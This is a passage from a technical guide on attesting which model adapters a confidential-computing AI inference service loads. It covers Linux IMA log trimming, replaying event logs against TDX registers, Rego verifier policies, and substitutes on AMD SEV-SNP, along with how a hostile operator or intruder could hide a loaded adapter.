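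The larger disagreement was over where to put the complexity. Arguing for trimming, Lumen (2025) wrote in *Add support for staging measurements for deletion* that staging was unnecessary if the aim was to free memory with as little new kernel code as possible, because a program outside the kernel could do everything a staged list did. Lumen also pointed out that a kexec at the wrong moment would destroy staged records, a danger trimming didn't have.

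Sassu (2025) replied in the same discussion that staging removes the need to search the log in advance for the right N. The kernel swaps the current list for an empty one very quickly, and an agent can then read and delete the old list without delaying new measurements. Such a delay would also hold up any program that opens an unmeasured file, because the program has to wait until IMA can add the file's record.

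James Bottomley probably gave the best argument for trimming. An agent has to match the log to a quote, and the log usually contains a few records newer than the quote. If the agent trims exactly up to the quote, those newer records stay where every agent already looks. With staging, they end up in a file outside the kernel, and Linux distributions would have to agree on where that file is and how to name the pieces. Sassu preferred to treat the kernel as a buffer that empties quickly and to leave such choices to other software, since users would want different things.

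The argument became sharper when Chen's second version reused parts of Sassu's code. Sassu (2025) replied, "This is not nice," in *IMA event log trimming*, and asked Chen to review the staging patch and send additions to it. Chen continued with a separate series until April 2026. By then, *trim N IMA event log records* (Chen, 2026) required an agent to supply both N and the total number of records deleted so far. The kernel refused the request if that total was out of date, to prevent two agents from deleting twice. Sassu found a serious bug in the patch that, with one setting, would make IMA look for duplicates in memory it had already freed.

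The merged code is Sassu's series, which includes both methods and meets most of the Microsoft engineers' requests. Staged records survive kexec, which Sassu credits to a suggestion from Lumen. The commit for deleting N records lists Chen as co-developer. It also removes most of the pause in Chen's first version, because IMA finds the Nth record without blocking anything, blocks new measurements only while it cuts the list there, and then frees the old part.

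The merged version lacks two features Chen wanted. It has no check on the running total, so agents have to coordinate among themselves. It also doesn't have IMA add a record to the log for each trim, and Zohar cites adding such a record as one reason for rejecting some earlier approaches. Without that record, a verifier sees only that replay fails, and has to ask the operator whether records were removed from the start of the log.

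### Who keeps the deleted records

Deleting a record doesn't change the register, so an operator who deletes an adapter's record can't pass off a shortened or altered log as complete. The program that stores old records therefore doesn't have to be trusted to protect the log's integrity.

The event log has to be stored reliably, because even an honest operator who has lost an adapter's record can't prove that the adapter was harmless. A verifier could try to guess the missing record. If it must be one of 300 known adapters at known paths, this takes at most 300 attempts, but with five missing records there are 2.4 trillion combinations to try.

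Whoever stores the old records can therefore block verification by deleting or withholding just one. The verifier can't distinguish a disk failure from an operator's attempt to hide adapter C, and it should reject the VM in both cases. If it made an exception for lost records, a dishonest operator could hide an adapter by deleting its record and claiming it was lost.

A hostile root user could already block verification by extending the register without writing to the log. The earlier records would still exist and match earlier quotes, so an investigator could find out what the service had loaded up to that point. If the attacker deleted the log instead, those records would also be lost unless someone had a copy.

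All this assumes that IMA has a working TPM or vTPM. If a separate program copies IMA's records into RTMR3 instead, it has to process each record before anyone deletes it.

Replying to Bottomley, who had spoken of removing records of no further use, Zohar (2025) objected in *IMA event log trimming* that the complete log has to exist somewhere to support several verifiers. If only the records that today's clients hadn't checked were kept, a hospital that connected next month couldn't check the earlier ones. Zohar (2026), reviewing the draft documentation, recommended a service that keeps every record since boot and can supply them from any point onward.

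It is safer for the service that stores removed records to send each batch to at least one party outside the cloud, as well as saving it on the confidential VM's own encrypted disk, because the host can delete that disk or restore an old copy. The copies need encryption if file paths contain customers' names. The service should also save a quote with each batch. Otherwise, after the VM restarts and its registers return to zero, there will be no signed value to check the old records against.

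### Saved batches and signed checkpoints

A verifier that has checked the first 100,000 records doesn't need them again. Zohar gives the example of Keylime, the attestation system that Narayanan and colleagues used. Its verifier can store how many records it has processed and the PCR value it reached. But this state is useful only to the verifier that holds it.

A verifier could sign a checkpoint, a statement that after 100,000 records the register contained a certain value and every record up to then met a named policy. A new client would start its replay from that value. For the log above, it would download a few hundred bytes and the records added since the checkpoint, instead of 16.7 MB.

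| | Saved batches | Signed checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Grows by 4 MB a day in the example | A few hundred bytes |
| Whom a new client has to trust for the old records | Nobody, because it can replay them against a quote | The verifier that signed |
| Checking old loads against a new policy | Possible | Impossible without the records |
| Effect of losing it | New clients can't replay the full history | Clients go back to the batches, or to an earlier checkpoint |

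An old checkpoint isn't dangerous in itself, since the operator must still supply every later record to reach the value in a fresh quote. A false checkpoint is dangerous because it can hide a record. If a careless or dishonest verifier signs a register value that includes adapter C, later clients will accept that value without seeing C's record. A client can reduce this risk by requiring checkpoints from two independent verifiers.

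The policy row matters more for AI services than for most software, because people often discover what an adapter does long after approving it. Suppose a researcher finds in January that adapter B leaks patient names when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The hospital can search the saved batches for B's digest to find out whether the service loaded it in December. A checkpoint shows only that B was acceptable under the December policy. Adding a list of distinct adapter digests to the checkpoint would fix this particular problem and add little data.

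Checkpoints and batches work well together, with checkpoints for everyday connections and batches for audits and clients that trust no other verifier. A smaller service may need neither if it can restart its VMs once a week, because even 1,000 adapter loads an hour produce only 28 MB of IMA records before the log starts again.

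## How a verifier replays and judges the log

A verifier that receives a quote and an event log first replays the log to check that it matches the quote, then decides whether to accept the loads in the log. The replay requires no knowledge of adapters or models, so the same code can serve every application. The decision depends on a policy that the verifier's owner has to write.

### The replay algorithm

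Suppose a loader extends RTMR3 with the hash of each log record. The verifier works in this order:

1. Check the quote's signature and the certificates that link it to the processor's maker, and reject revoked certificates.
2. Check that the report data matches the nonce the verifier sent and the key of the current connection.
3. Compare the launch measurement and the boot records with reference values. This identifies the loader that wrote the log.
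4. Start from the register's initial value, which is zero for RTMR3, or from a value stored after an earlier check.
5. If the running value equals the quoted one, accept every record so far and go to step 8.
6. Otherwise, take the next record and hash its bytes, ignoring any digest that came with it. If no records are left, reject the VM.
7. Extend the running value with that hash and return to step 5.
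8. Hold any later records until the next quote.
9. Apply the policy to each accepted record.

In Python, with `sha384` returning 48 raw bytes, steps 4 to 8 are:

```python
def replay(start, records, quoted):
    value = start
    if value == quoted:
        return [], records
    for i, record in enumerate(records, 1):
        value = sha384(value + sha384(record))
        if value == quoted:
            return records[:i], records[i:]
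    raise ValueError("log does not match quote")
```

The function returns the accepted records and the ones to hold. Replaying a log of 100,000 records requires 200,000 short hashes, which probably take less than a second, so downloading the log is usually slower.

In step 6, the verifier must ignore the supplied digests because they may not match the descriptions. Suppose a log lists one load as "adapter A" with digest 41 and another as "adapter B" with digest 17. An operator who wants to hide B could change its description to "adapter A" and leave the 17 alone. A verifier that replayed the supplied digests would still get 43 and would accept the false description. A verifier that hashed the description itself would get a different result and detect the change.

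Boot logs don't always allow this. When firmware measures a boot program, the digest covers the program, but the log contains only a description of it. The verifier has to look up the digest in its reference values and treat the description as a hint.

For an IMA record, the verifier hashes the template data, which contains the file's digest and path. The second field of the record is the template hash, according to the IMA documentation. Intel's *Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)* (2024), a guide to using IMA with Intel's attestation service, instead describes this field as the PCR's value before the extension. A verifier written from Intel's description would find no match in a valid log.

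Checking a TPM quote takes one more calculation, because the quote contains a single hash over all the selected PCRs. After each record, the verifier must hash the running value together with the known values of the other PCRs and compare the result with the hash in the quote. It's simpler to request a separate quote that covers only the adapter log's PCR.

### Why a log can run ahead of its quote

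A service keeps loading adapters while the verifier waits for its evidence. IMA writes each record to its log before it extends the PCR, and the VM can produce a quote between the two actions. In the toy example, loading adapter B after adapter A looks like this:

| Moment | Log | Register |
|---|---|---|
| Before the load | A | 41 |
| After the loader writes B's record | A, B | 41 |
| After the loader extends the register | A, B | 43 |

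A quote from the middle row contains 41, but the log already lists B. The verifier replays A's record, gets 41, accepts A and holds B. The IMA documentation recommends this treatment and doesn't count the extra record as a failure. If the loader extended the register first, the middle row would have 43 in the register and only A in the log, and no replay of that log could produce 43.

The agent that collects the evidence must fetch the quote before copying the log, as dstack does. Otherwise, a component loaded between the two steps would be reflected in the quote but missing from the copied log. When the quote is fetched first, the agent doesn't need a lock to prevent loads between the steps if the verifier stops replaying the log at the quoted value. It still needs the lock if the verifier replays the whole log and compares only the final result with the quote.

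TPM 1.2 returned the PCR values with the signature, but TPM 2.0 returns them through a separate command. IMA may measure another file between the two commands, so the PCR values may not match the quote. An agent could repeat both commands until the results agreed, but according to the IMA documentation, this can perform poorly and time out, especially soon after boot. A TDX quote avoids the problem because it contains the RTMR values.

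An application that writes its own RTMR3 log can keep the log from falling behind by following these rules:

- Write the complete record before extending the register, and hold one lock for both actions.
- If the extension fails, retry it or remove the record before logging anything else. An unextended record in the middle of the log makes every later replay fail.
- Fetch the quote before copying the log.
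- Leave out an incomplete last line, because the copy may catch the loader halfway through a write.

The register doesn't yet protect the records that the verifier holds, so the operator could have invented them. The verifier shouldn't believe a record that the service has unloaded adapter B until a later quote covers it. But if a record lists a forbidden adapter, a cautious client could stop sending prompts immediately.

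### A second round with three new records

After a successful replay, the verifier can store the register's value and start the next replay from it. Suppose it accepted A and B at 9:00 and stored 43. At 9:10 it requests another quote and receives three new records. Adapter C has the digest 29.

| New record | Calculation | Running value |
|---|---|---|
| Load C | 4329 leaves 61 | 61 |
| Load A again | 6141 leaves 30 | 30 |
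| Load B again | 3017 leaves 10 | 10 |

The second quote contains 30, so the verifier accepts the first two records and holds the third. It then stores 30 and notes that it has processed four records. If nothing else loads before the next quote, that quote contains 10. The verifier extends 30 with the held record, gets 10 and accepts the record.

The verifier also has to store the random number that the loader recorded at boot and any information its policy needs, such as which adapter each name refers to. After a restart, a replay from 30 fails, so the verifier has to request the full log and replay it from zero. If that replay succeeds and the log has a new random number from boot, the verifier uses its policy to decide whether the restart is acceptable.

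According to the IMA documentation, a long-running machine eventually measures most of its files, so later rounds contain few or no new records. A service that keeps loading new adapters never reaches that point, but each round still covers only the loads since the previous one.

### One log for each register

If two programs extend one register and keep separate logs, the verifier has to find out how their records interleave. Two logs of ten records each allow

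$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

orders. This assumes that the quote covers all 20 records. Because either log can run ahead of the quote, the verifier also has to try every shorter combination, which raises the total to

$$\binom{22}{11} - 1 = 705{,}431.$$

A computer can try that many in seconds. For the two logs of 20 records described earlier, the total rises from about 138 billion to 538 billion, and trying them all at a million per second would take about six days.

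Programs can keep separate logs if they take turns extending the register. Each new log can start with a line that records the register's current value, which the verifier can compare with the value it gets by replaying the previous log. Confidential Containers' *Specification for Attestation Agent Event Log* includes such a line, which starts with `INIT` and contains the hash algorithm and the register's value when the agent started.

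A verifier must require the log's starting value to be zero or to match the value at the end of another log it has already checked. Suppose it accepted any starting value, and an operator loaded adapter C before the agent started. The register would then contain 29, the log would begin with `INIT` and 29, and the replay would succeed without any record of C.

### Log formats

The main formats differ in how much of a record the digest covers.

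| Format | Contents of a record | What the digest covers | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCG2 | Register number, event type, one digest per hash algorithm, event data | Depends on the event type | Firmware boot logs |
| Canonical Event Log | Record number, register number, digests, content | Depends on the content type | Combining logs from several sources |
| IMA | PCR number, template hash, template name, template data | Normally the template data | The Linux kernel's file measurements |
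| Confidential Containers | A line of text with a domain, an operation and content | The whole line | Events from containers and applications |

TCG2 comes from the Trusted Computing Group, which also designed the *Canonical Event Log Format* to put different logs into one structure. The format can contain firmware and IMA records, and can be encoded in a compact binary form, in JSON, or in CBOR, a binary relative of JSON.

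Google's container launcher uses the canonical format. In *Fix bug dropping CEL in launcher attestations*, alexmwu (2024) restored a log that a rewrite of the launcher's code had accidentally left out. A new test showed that the bug caused the container's image name to come back empty. A policy that only checked for forbidden images would have found none. Policies should therefore reject a missing log, even if the register's value is valid.

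### The kernel debate over a text log

Linux has no log of its own for RTMRs because its developers couldn't agree on one. The argument began in February 2024 over patches by Samuel Ortiz that let programs extend a register but kept no log. James Bottomley wanted programs to give the kernel a complete log entry. The kernel would write the entry and extend the register together, so that programs couldn't cause a mismatch between the two. Xing replied that programs could keep them consistent by locking the log file. A malicious program might hold the lock forever, but Xing considered a VM with such a program untrustworthy anyway.

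Xing also doubted that verifiers needed a log for the boot process, arguing that everything in it was static. Bottomley answered that boot measurements change and that Keylime's developers had learned early on that PCR values alone couldn't define a machine's state. dstack's later firmware upgrade, which added four events to RTMR0, supports Bottomley's view. Dan Williams, Xing's colleague at Intel, also sided with Bottomley, warning that the kernel community usually regrets interfaces that rely on programs to use them correctly.

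They also disagreed about the log's format. Bottomley favoured TCG2 because existing tools can read it, and called IMA's separate format a mistake. Xing pointed out that TCG2's event types were designed for firmware, and suggested a text file with one event per line. The kernel would hash the whole line, and the first word would be a web address where readers could find the format of the rest. Bottomley replied with a link to a cartoon about how attempts to replace competing standards add to their number.

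Xing's better argument against the Canonical Event Log is that each digest covers only part of its event, and the content type determines which part. A verifier therefore has to understand every content type in a log before it can replay the log. If the digest covers the whole line, any verifier can replay the log and leave the meaning of each line to a separate policy.

In September, Xing (2024), in *[PATCH RFC 0/3] tsm*, posted patches with a text log for each register. A line marked `SYNC` would contain the register's earlier value, so a verifier could connect the new log to the firmware's. Bottomley objected that this design would make it harder to support TPMs later, and that a universal interface has to work on physical machines too. Xing answered that the interface could include PCRs, and that programs could wrap the text lines in TCG2 or canonical records.

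The patches no longer included the log by March 2025. When another reviewer, Kuppuswamy Sathyanarayanan, asked why, Xing answered that it was difficult to define a format for all applications. The kernel didn't have to solve that problem, so the patches omitted the log "for now".

Every application now has to keep its own log and register consistent, which Bottomley wanted to avoid. Even experts can get this wrong. During the debate, Sathyanarayanan described extending the register before writing the log entry as the right approach, but that order would let a quote include a measurement that is not yet in the log.

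The text format survives in Confidential Containers, where an adapter record could look like this:

```
example.org/adapters load {"name":"my-adapter","adapter":"sha384:7c1e...04"}
```

The specification forbids line breaks within an event. Otherwise, if a customer chose an adapter name containing a line break, the verifier would read one event as two and every replay would fail. The sample output in *Runtime Attestation* shows a text event inside a TCG2 record, so the project seems to have combined the two formats that Xing and Bottomley argued about.

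### How existing verifiers treat runtime events

Three widely documented verifiers can check events from after boot, but none of them comes with a policy for AI adapters.

| Verifier | Runtime log | Response to an unacceptable record |
|---|---|---|
| Keylime | IMA | Alerts users and removes the machine from its cluster |
| Trustee, from Confidential Containers | Text events from the Attestation Agent | Depends on the owner's policy |
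| Intel Trust Authority | IMA | Marks the policy as unmatched, or issues no token |

Keylime compares IMA's measurements with an allowlist. This suits adapters that the server reads as files, provided the IMA policy covers them. But Intel's paper on IMA in TDX notes that Keylime doesn't verify that a VM runs on confidential hardware, so the operator needs another service for that. Narayanan and colleagues added this check for AMD machines by changing Keylime's registration server.

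With Confidential Containers, a loader can send its events to the Attestation Agent through a local web address. Each request contains a domain, an operation and content. After Trustee checks the agent's log, it issues a token that lists the events, each with a field called `digest_matches_event`. A policy should require this field to be true.

The caller chooses the domain, so a policy shouldn't treat it as proof of which program sent the event. Confidential Containers currently defines only one operation of its own, `PullImage`, which records a container image's name and digest. An AI service has to define its own adapter events.

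Intel Trust Authority is a cloud service that checks evidence and returns a signed token. It added support for IMA logs in October 2024, according to Intel's *What's New* (2025). If a log doesn't replay, the service returns an error. Intel says the service compares the final result of the replay with the PCR, so it may be less tolerant of extra records than the IMA documentation recommends.

By default, the service issues a token even if the VM fails the customer's policy, and lists that policy under `policy_ids_unmatched`, so a client that checks only the token's signature would accept the VM. To avoid this, the client has to either read the lists of matched and unmatched policies or request the `PolicyMustMatch` option, which makes the service withhold the token unless every policy matches.

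Intel's sample policy is risky for adapters because it checks only the latest IMA record for a path. A policy for adapters should check every record. IMA normally drops duplicate records, so an operator could load forbidden adapter C, replace it with approved adapter A at the same path, and then restore C. The log would still end with A, and the policy would accept the log while the server used C.

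The sample log also uses SHA-1 for its file digests. Researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 digest, so an attacker could prepare two adapters that share a digest, get the harmless one approved, and serve the other. IMA should use SHA-256 or stronger for adapters.

Intel offers a ready-made policy for firmware and kernels. The *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* (2025) explains that Intel's service replays the boot log against the vTPM on Microsoft's cloud and against the RTMRs on Google's. This covers step 3 of the algorithm, but a service that keeps its own adapter log in RTMR3 still needs code to replay that log and judge its records.

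### A sample policy

Imamura describes two ways to judge an IMA record, either allowing certain combinations of path and hash or denying them. Denying known bad digests works well for old library versions, but poorly against a hostile operator, who can change one weight in an adapter and get a new digest. An adapter policy should therefore accept only listed digests.

This example uses Rego, the policy language of Intel Trust Authority and Trustee. It assumes that the verifier has already replayed the log and put the accepted records in `input.events`:

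```rego
package adapters

import rego.v1

approved := {
  "sha384:7c1e...04",
  "sha384:d85a...21",
}

base_model := "sha384:e2b9...5f"

default allow := false

allow if {
  count(input.events) > 0
  every event in input.events {
    acceptable(event)
  }
}

acceptable(event) if {
  event.type == "boot-v1"
}

acceptable(event) if {
  event.type == "lora-load-v1"
  event.adapter in approved
  event.base_model == base_model
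}

acceptable(event) if {
  event.type in {"activate-v1", "unload-v1"}
  event.adapter in approved
}
```

The `boot-v1` event contains the loader's random boot number. Suppose a log has this event, a load of approved adapter A, and a `plugin-load-v1` event. The policy has no rule for `plugin-load-v1`, so the verifier rejects the whole log. If the verifier skipped unknown types, an operator could load a plugin and still pass verification.

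The policy also needs the check that the log isn't empty, because in Rego a condition on every item of an empty list is true. Without that check, the policy would accept a VM that sent no records. The verifier has to evaluate the policy on the whole history or, in later rounds, skip the evaluation if there are no new records.

A verifier that rejects unknown event types can lock clients out after a harmless update. If a new loader adds a `cache-cleared-v1` event, every verifier will reject the service until the verifier's owner updates the policy. The operator should publish new event types before using them. A production policy would also check the adapter's scale, its target layers and the tokenizer, since an approved adapter can behave differently if any of them changes.

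### Loads between two quotes

A quote can't cover an adapter that loads after it. If the hospital requests a quote every ten minutes, the operator can load adapter C just after one quote and use it for almost ten minutes before the next. Unless the VM restarts first, the next quote will reveal C, but by then the hospital will already have sent its notes.

More frequent quotes shorten this gap. A measured loader could close it by ending every client's connection before activating a new adapter, so each client must check a new quote before sending another prompt. This would be practical for a service that changes adapters once a day, but not for one that loads them every few seconds.

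Tokens can make the gap longer. A token that an attestation service issues for an hour still describes the loads at the time of the quote. The client should therefore check the quote's age as well as the token's expiry time, and it needs a nonce in the quote. Intel's example command for Google's machines includes `--no-verifier-nonce`, so a client that copies it should supply its own nonce.

### What the log reveals about customers

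Each client needs the records of other customers' adapters to judge every load on a shared server. IMA records full paths, so every other client can learn from `/srv/adapters/st-anne-oncology/v3.safetensors` that St Anne's uses the service for oncology. Intel Trust Authority copies these paths into its tokens, which can spread them further.

The simplest way to protect customers' identities is to use random identifiers in paths and adapter names, and to keep the list of customers elsewhere. A plain hash of the customer's name isn't enough, because anyone can hash a list of likely customers, such as hospitals, and look for a match.

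The operator could also send only the hash of another customer's record. The replay would still succeed, but the verifier couldn't tell whether the hidden record described an adapter or a plugin. It would be better to send the full log to an independent verifier that both customers trust, and have it issue a token that omits the individual records. Clients that want to check the log themselves would need separate VMs.

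### Stolen attestation keys

Replay depends entirely on the signature over the register's value. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can fake a harmless log, calculate the matching register value, and sign a quote that contains it. All nine of the verifier's steps would then pass unless the maker had revoked the key's certificate. Researchers published low-cost physical attacks on confidential-computing hardware in 2025 and 2026, and Imamura treats them as a reason to consider where a machine is hosted and who can reach it.

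## Platforms without extendable registers, and the substitutes

AMD SEV-SNP, the main alternative to Intel TDX, has no register that software in a confidential VM can extend, so a verifier has no register value to compare with a replayed adapter log. An AI service on AMD machines therefore needs a substitute. Some substitutes protect the log about as well as an RTMR does, but others stop protecting it once someone breaks into the VM.

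### Which platforms have registers

Ortiz (2024), in *[RFC PATCH v2 0/4] tsm*, listed Intel TDX, Arm CCA and RISC-V CoVE as designs whose signed reports include registers that a VM can extend after launch. AMD was not on the list. The table adds other hardware that protects AI services. Locking a register freezes it at its current value.

| Platform | Registers its software can extend | Hash | Lockable | Available in Linux in late 2026 |
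|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | 4 | SHA-384 | No | Yes, since version 6.16 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | None | SHA-384, for the launch measurement | Not applicable | Signed reports only |
| Arm CCA | 4 | SHA-256 or SHA-512 | Apparently not | Proposed in April 2026, apparently not merged |
| RISC-V CoVE | Depends on the implementation | Depends on the implementation | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | 16 | SHA-384 | Yes | Yes, through `/dev/nsm` |
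| Intel SGX | None | SHA-256, for the program's measurement | Not applicable | Signed reports only |
| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | None | SHA-384, for firmware measurements | Not applicable | Signed reports, through NVIDIA's driver |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | None open to customers | Not applicable | Not applicable | No, because it runs Apple's own system |

Arm's design is the closest to Intel's. Mujawar (2026), in *[PATCH 1/3] arm64*, gives the launch measurement index 0 and the registers REM0 to REM3 indexes 1 to 4. As with TDX, this makes it easy to confuse a register's number with its index. The VM's configuration determines the hash algorithm, which *[PATCH 3/3] virt* includes in each file's name, such as `rem0:sha512`. That patch's documentation dates the files to Linux 6.16, but that version came out months before Mujawar posted the patches, so it would not include them.

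The host also needs Linux support before it can run an Arm confidential VM. Version 15 of the patch series for that support, *[PATCH v15 00/37] arm64*, had 37 patches in July 2026. By 3 August, the testing service syzbot (2026) had version 16, with 45 patches, in its queue.

AWS Nitro Enclaves have the most registers and are the only platform in the table with a clear way to lock them. An enclave is a small VM split off from a customer's main one. Imamura notes that its isolation relies on Amazon's hypervisor, so it suits a client who trusts Amazon but not the AI company. The signed attestation document includes only locked registers, so a service would have to lock a register before a client could see it and then start another. This allows at most 16 signed updates, which is enough for a few models loaded at startup but not for a long adapter log.

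Linux's common interface for measurement registers has no way to mark a register as locked. *Measurement Registers*, in the kernel documentation, defines flags for registers that software can read, registers that software can write, and registers whose value may change after a write, but none for locked registers.

### Why SEV-SNP's launch values can't record a later load

SEV-SNP's launch measurement works much like an extendable register, but it closes before the VM runs its first instruction. AMD's firmware specification of January 2025 describes the sequence:

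1. The host adds memory to the new VM with the command SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE. For each 4 KB page, AMD's security processor hashes the contents and adds that hash, the page's type and its address to the running launch digest.
2. The host calls SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH and supplies HOST_DATA, a 32-byte value that the firmware stores without interpreting.
3. The firmware marks the VM as running. Both commands now fail, because they work only on a VM that is still launching.

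A running VM can send the firmware nine kinds of request. Four are for checking processor features, deriving a key, fetching a report and reading clock information, and the other five are for moving VMs between machines. None adds a digest to the launch measurement or changes HOST_DATA, so both fields stay the same when vLLM loads an adapter after boot.

The launch measurement can also miss data that was present at launch. The host can add a page as "unmeasured", and the firmware then records zeros in place of the hash of the page's contents. The measurement shows where the page is but not what it contains. A loader that read its adapter list from such a page would be trusting the host.

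Only the report data can carry new information from a running VM, and it keeps no record of earlier loads.

### What a GPU's attestation covers

A confidential GPU signs its own evidence, but that evidence doesn't identify the weights in its memory. In PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on the GPU to attest only its boot ROM, its firmware and whether it is in confidential mode. The GPU's evidence would be the same whether adapter A or adapter C was loaded.

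The GPU's evidence still supports the load record. The loader's digest describes the bytes it sent, which the host could change afterwards if the GPU weren't protected. Confidential mode prevents this, although a hostile program in the VM might still be able to overwrite the weights.

The VM should check the GPU's evidence before sending any weights, and its own quote should include that evidence or a hash of it, as PAL\*M's does. Otherwise an operator could pair an honest VM's quote with evidence from a GPU in another machine. PAL\*M's threat model excludes physical attacks, such as swapping the GPU.

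A loader could also copy the weights back from the GPU and hash them again. But inference engines often rearrange or compress weights as they load them, so the new hash would rarely match the published digest. The verifier would need a separate reference value for each engine version and GPU layout.

### A vTPM in a more privileged layer

The closest equivalent to an RTMR on SEV-SNP is a PCR in a vTPM that runs in VMPL0, the VM's most privileged level, as in the design by Narayanan and colleagues.

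At launch, AMD's firmware generates four keys for encrypting the VM's requests, one for each privilege level, and puts them all in one page of memory. The firmware allows a request to specify only the sender's own level or a less privileged one. If the kernel could read the key for VMPL0, it could obtain reports that appeared to come from the vTPM, so the layer has to remove that key before it gives the kernel access to the page.

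Availability may be the main obstacle, because the cloud provider has to let the customer start a VM with this layer or provide a layer whose code the verifier can check. AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026) defines how a kernel and the privileged layer communicate. AMD last revised it in March 2026, so it is still maintaining the approach.

A service could put a much smaller program in VMPL0 that only extends a hash and reports the result. It would have less code that could contain bugs, but existing software such as IMA and Keylime is designed to use a TPM.

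### A hash chain in report data

Where no vTPM is available, ordinary software in the VM can imitate a register. An agent keeps a value called the head in its memory and updates it for every load using the same formula as an RTMR. When a client sends a nonce, the agent puts a hash of the nonce and the head in the report data:

```python
def record_load(record):
    with lock:
        log.append(record)
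        chain.head = sha384(chain.head + sha384(record))

def evidence(nonce, connection_key):
    with lock:
        records, head = list(log), chain.head
    data = sha512(b"load-chain-v1" + sha384(nonce)
                  + sha384(connection_key) + head)
    return get_report(data), records
```

SHA-512 produces 64 bytes, the exact size of the field. The label at the start stops anyone from passing off a report that the VM requested for another purpose as evidence about loads. The agent hashes the nonce and the key separately so that nobody can move bytes from one to the other without changing the result.

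In the toy example, the service has loaded A and B, so the head is 43. The client sends the nonce 58. The toy hash turns 5843 into 23, and the signed report contains 23. The client replays the log, gets 43, hashes 5843 and also gets 23. If someone deletes A from the log on its way to the client, the replay gives 17. The client then hashes 5817, gets 94 instead of 23, and rejects the log.

The chain has some advantages over a register. The agent copies the log and the head together, so they always match, and the verifier never has to hold records for the next quote. The agent can also keep any number of chains, so it could give each customer one, whereas TDX has only one register to spare for applications. In the discussion of Xing's patches *[PATCH v2 0/4] tsm*, James Bottomley argued that parts of a system that don't trust each other need separate registers and logs, so that each can replay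 its own.

Mao and Chang (2025), in *PDRIMA*, built a similar system for Arm TrustZone, an older technology that divides a device between an ordinary operating system and a protected one. The protected system keeps a hash-chained log and four software PCRs, and signs them together with the verifier's nonce. The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. But the log is stored in the same system whose programs it measures, so an attacker who took over that system's kernel could presumably rewrite the log.

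A confidential VM has the same weakness. The hardware signs whatever report data it receives, and the report shows the privilege level of the requesting software but doesn't identify the program. Any process that can request a report can therefore supply a false head. With an RTMR, a rogue process that requests a quote still gets the true register value. The operator should give only the agent access to the report interface and run vLLM under another account.

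A loader crash can also erase the head, whereas an RTMR would keep its value. SEV-SNP helps the client detect the loss, because each report contains a REPORT_ID that the firmware generates for a VM and keeps for as long as that VM runs. If a new head doesn't continue from the one a client saved, but the REPORT_ID is unchanged, then the VM hasn't restarted and either someone has reset the chain or the agent has lost it. A changed REPORT_ID doesn't prove a restart, because a VM also gets a new one when it migrates.

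### A permitted list fixed at launch

Instead of recording what loads, a service can limit what is able to load. Confidential Containers does this for container images: the host puts the hash of a policy in HOST_DATA on SEV-SNP or MRCONFIGID on TDX, and software in the VM enforces the policy. Adapted from Imamura's account of that system, a verifier of adapters would check that:

- the launch measurement matches a loader that enforces the list;
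- HOST_DATA or MRCONFIGID matches the hash of the expected list;
- every adapter digest on the list is acceptable.

The host passes the list to the VM separately. Before using it, the loader fetches a hardware report and compares the list's hash with the report's HOST_DATA value. A hostile host can supply both a false list and its hash, so the comparison succeeds and the VM starts normally. AMD lets a VM's owner sign the expected launch digest, and the firmware refuses to start a different image, but that signature doesn't cover HOST_DATA. Only the verifier's second check detects the false list.

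The list shows only what could have loaded. If it includes 300 adapters, the hospital has to accept all 300, since the service might have used any of them to answer the hospital's prompt. The service can narrow this down by sending, with each answer, report data that includes the digest of the adapter it used.

Adding adapter 301 changes the hash and requires a new launch. On SEV-SNP, it also changes the secret key that the firmware can derive for the VM, because the firmware always mixes HOST_DATA into that key. Many designs use the key to encrypt saved files. In those designs, a VM launched with the longer list can't read files that the old VM encrypted, so the service needs another way to transfer them, such as a key server that checks the new VM's report.

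HOST_DATA could contain the hash of a public key instead. The loader would then accept any adapter signed with the matching private key, including one made after launch. This avoids the relaunch but weakens the guarantee, because the verifier must trust the signer's later choices.

Migration seems to create a security gap in the SEV-SNP version. When a VM migrates itself without a separate migration agent, the firmware on the new machine imports the VM's state but keeps the HOST_DATA that the new host supplied at launch. A VM enforcing a bad list could then produce reports whose HOST_DATA matches a good one. The VM's own privileged software has to take part in this kind of migration, so leaving migration code out of the boot image prevents it. A loader that must support migration should compare its list with HOST_DATA again after every move.

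### Relaunching for every change

The simplest substitute is to launch a new virtual machine whenever the adapter changes. The host puts the SHA-256 digest of the one permitted adapter in HOST_DATA, and the loader rejects anything else. The verifier compares a single value instead of replaying a log.

The drawback is the time a new VM takes to start. With the restart times that Li and colleagues measured, a service that relaunched every ten minutes would be unavailable for 15% to 33% of the time. The operator can avoid the interruption by starting the new VM before stopping the old one, but this needs a second GPU for two or three minutes. Relaunching is the best choice for an adapter that changes once a week, but a server with hundreds of adapters would need hundreds of VMs.

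Clients also have to reconnect and check the new VM. This closes the gap between quotes described earlier because, if the loader works correctly, a connection to one VM can never lead to an adapter that the VM's launch values don't cover. A relaunch also removes an intruder from memory, but not from any disk the new VM reuses.

### What survives a break-in

Suppose a service loads adapter A and then a hostile plugin, C. The loader correctly records C before running it. C's digest is 29, and 4129 leaves a remainder of 55, so the register or the chain's head contains 55. C then runs, exploits a kernel bug and gains full control of the operating system.

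On a TDX machine, C can't remove its own record undetected. If it deletes its entry from the log, replaying the log gives 41 while the quote contains 55, so the verifier rejects the service. A PCR in a vTPM running at VMPL0 gives the same protection.

If the service uses a software chain, C can set the head to 41 and delete its record. When the hospital sends the nonce 58, C requests a report containing 21, which is the toy hash of 5841. The signature, nonce and launch measurement are all valid, and the hospital also gets 21 when it replays a log that lists only A, so it sends its notes.

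| Evidence | Loads recorded before the break-in | Loads after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| RTMR, or a PCR in a VMPL0 vTPM | The intruder can't remove them | The intruder can omit them or add false ones |
| Software chain in the operating system | The intruder can rewrite them | The intruder can omit them or add false ones |
| Permitted list in HOST_DATA or MRCONFIGID | The list stays the same, but never showed which adapters loaded | The intruder can ignore the list |

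The history that a register preserves often includes the load that caused the break-in.

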